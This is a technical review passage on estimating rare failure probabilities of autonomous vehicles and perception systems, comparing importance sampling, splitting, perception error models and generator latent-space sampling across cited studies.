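Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other cars. They sampled 426 variables: 18 initial positions and speeds, four weather settings and 404 weights of the neural network that drove the other cars. A ten-second run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. This happened in about one run in 10,000, which they converted to once per 1,250 miles. Their reference value for this rate came from roughly 160,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, which would contain about 16 failures, so it is accurate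 to about 25%.

Splitting, started from 450 scenes, had as little as a tenth of the variance of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. Plain Monte Carlo did better for events more common than about one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then fitted a normalizing flow to the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns Gaussian variables into data through invertible steps, so its density is easy to compute. Using the flow as the importance-sampling proposal reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with plain Monte Carlo, even after they gave plain Monte Carlo extra runs to account for the computation used by splitting.

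The earlier *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method on about 500 variables. It limited the shift in each driver-network weight's mean to 0.01, partly to keep the likelihood ratios stable. Small increases in the shift can cause weight degeneracy in problems of this size. For 404 independent Gaussian variables, the second moment of the likelihood ratio is 57 when each mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations and 10 million when each shifts by 0.2.

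The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo, not counting the runs used for learning. For a controller that used no camera, 500,000 learning runs and 100,000 final draws gave an estimated event rate of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. A separate 1.3 million plain Monte Carlo runs gave 12.4 in a million. If the true rate is 12.4 in a million, plain Monte Carlo with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 in a million. For the camera-based controller, learning took only 20,000 runs, and importance sampling kept an advantage.

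With very few scene parameters, weight degeneracy hardly arises. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tests a neural network that finds the runway in images from a flight simulator. It varies only the glide slope and the distance to the runway, and uses a statistical model to choose 999 approaches to simulate. The network missed the runway in 571 of them. Weighting the statistical model's predictions over a grid of approaches gave a failure probability of 0.58%. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in 999 runs, for a relative error of about 41%. The true failure probability is unknown, and according to the paper, the estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches.

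A rendered test gives the probability that the system fails in the simulator when scenes follow the assumed distribution. This probability omits failures caused by pixel detail the renderer does not produce, which might include lens smears or unusual reflections, and it can include failures caused only by rendering flaws. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic renderer. Their simulator also lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have, so some of the crashes they found might not happen on the road.

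### Sampling perception errors

A perception error model replaces the camera and the detector, so the simulator does not need to render images. The model is trained on the detector's results for real images. Given a description of the scene, it returns the probability that the detector will detect an obstacle. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that photorealism may be unnecessary if the model represents the distribution of perception errors well enough.

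Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this to automatic braking. They trained an error model on 37,498 obstacles in street photographs, each described by 14 numbers for its type, position, rotation and visibility. In their scenario, a car follows another at 70 km/h and has to brake automatically when the front car stops. The model determines at each of 100 time steps whether the detector sees the car ahead, so a run has 100 yes-or-no variables.

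| Method | Runs | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection probability of 50% at every step | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection probability of 50% at every step | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 1,000 for learning, 100 for the estimate | 52 of the last 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

*Results of Innes and Ramamoorthy, averaged over ten repetitions.*

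The 50% proposal shows extreme weight degeneracy. If the true detection rate is 99%, each step multiplies the second moment of the ordinary weight by 1.96, so it reaches about 10²⁹ after 100 steps. Although most runs crashed, the estimates were about 30 orders of magnitude below the adaptive estimate. The reported standard error for 100 runs was only 18% of the estimate, too small to indicate the problem.

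The adaptive proposal chooses the detection probability from the distance between the cars. It keeps nearly the original rate while the cars are far apart and lowers it only when a missed detection could cause a crash, so the other steps add almost nothing to the spread of the weights. During learning, Innes and Ramamoorthy raised the weights to the power 0.1, because otherwise a few runs dominated the fit. The final estimate still has a standard error of 76%, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs for a 10% error.

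Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also let the proposal depend on the current state. They report more accurate estimates on four sequential systems than plain Monte Carlo or earlier importance-sampling methods produced.

A crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is hard to believe for a real car. The error model draws each detection independently once the scene is given, but glare that hides a car in one image will probably hide it in the next. Persistence makes an enormous difference when a crash requires many misses in a row:

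| Chance that one miss follows another | Probability of missing 20 images in a row |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 50% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

*The detector misses 1% of images overall. Twenty images cover one second.*

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) supports this concern. In its simulations, the safety impact of perception errors was directly related to how long they persisted, and the paper concludes that these errors cannot be treated as isolated events.

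Errors in the estimated miss rate also multiply over a sequence of images. Even if the images are independent, a miss rate of 2% instead of 1% makes 20 misses in a row about a million times more likely. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that estimating a reliable component's failure rate accurately takes a large amount of data. If the detector misses one obstacle in 10,000 in some kind of scene, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes about a million labelled examples.

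The estimate is therefore the probability of a crash if the detector's errors follow the fitted model. Unlike a renderer, the model reflects misses caused by real pixel detail, but only through their average frequency in the training images. It leaves out crashes that happen because an unrecorded cause of misses, such as low sun, persists from image to image. Innes and Ramamoorthy also left out false detections, which can make a car brake unnecessarily, and acknowledge that weather and time of day affect real detectors.

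### Sampling a generator's latent variables

Image generators turn random numbers, called latent variables, into images. The latent variables usually follow a standard Gaussian, so the analyst can sample them from a proposal and compute the weights exactly, even if the density of the resulting images is unknown. Markov chain moves that preserve a Gaussian also work on the latent variables, which makes subset simulation possible.

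Some generators do not reduce the number of dimensions. A normalizing flow is invertible, so it needs as many latent variables as the image has pixel values. A diffusion model starts from noise of the same size as the image and removes it in many steps, usually adding fresh noise at each. With fresh noise at each of 50 steps, generating a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 7.5 million random numbers. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders can use far fewer latent variables.

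Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested latent sampling on three simulated vehicles, though not on images, in *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*. They trained a normalizing flow on the states that the simulator produced, drew an ellipsoid in latent space around known failures and estimated the probability that a sample lands inside it. The table gives their results with the cross-entropy method.

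| System | State variables | Failure probability | Error when sampling latent variables | Error when sampling the original variables | Plain Monte Carlo error with the flow's training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 0.72% | +48% (8%) | −54% (27%) | 4% |
| Cornering race car | 8 | 0.62% | −4% (1%) | −1% (66%) | 2% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 12 | 0.43% | −61.5% (0.1%) | −100% (0%) | 1.5% |

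*Mean relative error, with the standard deviation between repetitions in parentheses. The last column is calculated from the number of training runs.*

Sampling the latent variables instead of the original ones produced failures that matched the real ones better and needed fewer draws. On the F-16, sampling the original variables gave an estimate of almost zero. The latent estimate was still 61.5% too low, but its scatter was only 0.1%, so an analyst would think it was accurate. Both the flow and the ellipsoid can cause such a bias, and the published errors don't show how much each contributed.

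The flows also required 100,000, 500,000 and one million simulations to train. Counting the failures in those simulations would have estimated each probability to within 4%. Kruse and colleagues point out that an analyst can reuse a trained flow when the definition of failure changes. That could save many simulations, provided the flow is accurate in the new failure region.

Researchers have so far used diffusion models mostly to find failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling*, Delecki and colleagues repeatedly retrain the model on the noise sequences that brought the system closest to failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that up to 21.34% of its generated sensor-noise sequences led to collisions. In one scenario, compared with plain Monte Carlo, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures in two outlying groups and too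 many in a rare one.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, make the link to importance sampling explicit. They multiply the learned density by exp(βS), where the score S is higher for inputs closer to failure and β sets the strength of the change. The weight back to the learned density is proportional to exp(−βS), so it depends only on the score, however many variables there are. If S is normal with standard deviation σ under the learned model, the second moment of the weight is exp(β²σ²). With Gaussian latent variables and a linear score, the new density is the original Gaussian shifted in one direction. However, their generative model is meant to suggest tests and need not represent the real system, so reweighting gives a probability under the model that may differ from the real one.

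An embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to summarise an input, can also help when the analyst samples in a different space. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses positions in an embedding as the graded failure score for subset simulation. On perturbed MNIST digits, the mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than with a conventional score. This supplies the missing score, but the chains still need moves that preserve the input distribution.

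For images, latent sampling gives the probability that the system fails on the generator's output, which excludes failures on images the generator can't make. *Regularising Inverse Problems with Generative Machine Learning Models* (2021) finds that sampling far from the usual latent values gives poor images, and notes that some real images may lie outside a generator's range. This problem particularly affects rare failures, because a training set of a million images contains on average about three examples of a condition that occurs 3.4 times in a million, which gives the generator almost nothing to learn from.

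### When several hundred latent variables are still too many

Moving from 150,528 pixel values to 512 latent variables makes the same error per variable far less harmful, but it can still ruin an estimate. Take the flat boundary at 4.5, now in latent space:

| Proposal in the 511 directions irrelevant to failure | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| Same as f | 510 |
| Centred on the average of 100 failures | about 100,000 |
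| 10% too wide | 1.5 million |

The number of latent variables also grows over time. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a learned simulator for camera-guided robots. At every time step, the simulator draws a new random state made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. If each variable contributes a second moment of 1.1, the product is 21 after one step and about 18 trillion after ten.

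The effective dimension determines which of these outcomes occurs. If failure depends on five latent directions and the proposal leaves the other 507 as they are under f, only those five contribute to the weights. But the analyst has to find them, and a generator's latent coordinates need not correspond to the causes of failure. A proposal that adjusts every latent variable slightly has a high effective dimension, even when failure depends on only a few directions.

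### Do a few scene variables carry most of the risk?

Some researchers on vehicle testing would say that the dimension of the images hardly matters, because crashes depend mainly on a few variables, such as another car's speed at a critical moment. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a test environment built on this idea. It applies importance sampling only to the critical variables and draws the others from their natural distribution, so they cancel from the weight. If this view is right, a rendered test or an error model with well-chosen variables loses little.

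The OpenPilot failures give it some support. Norden and colleagues reduced the 426 variables to two dimensions and saw four clusters of failures, separated by weather and by the relative speeds of the cars. In replays, direct sunlight and heavy rain interfered with the vision system. In one crash, the system registered uncertainty about the car ahead, but the planner still accelerated.

But the clusters are weaker evidence than they appear. They come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failures vary most, not necessarily the directions that cause failure. The assumed weather was also already split into two groups, with cloudiness either below 30 or above 60 on the simulator's scale. A better test would compare each variable's distribution among failures with its distribution under f.

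*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 65% to 93% of perception errors in two driving datasets fell below its thresholds for critical errors. Most errors therefore seem to matter little, but this does not show that a few variables can identify the dangerous ones.

The error model of Innes and Ramamoorthy provides evidence against the idea that scene variables determine when the detector fails. If they did, a model given those variables should predict the detector's misses well. With 14 variables, the model's prediction loss was only 13% lower than that of always predicting the average detection rate. It scored 0.78 on a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lighting, weather or other unrecorded scene variables might explain the remaining error, but so might pixel detail that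 no short list of variables captures.

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that driving is not only prone to rare events but also high-dimensional, because weather, roads and the behaviour of other road users all matter. Each kind of crash could still depend mainly on a few variables, which differ from one kind to another. Researchers could test this more directly by collecting many real images of closely matched scenes and measuring how often the detector's result changes between them. If the result rarely changes, the scene variables account for most of the risk from perception errors. If it changes often, a low-dimensional test needs a realistic model of the remaining variation, including how long each error lasts.
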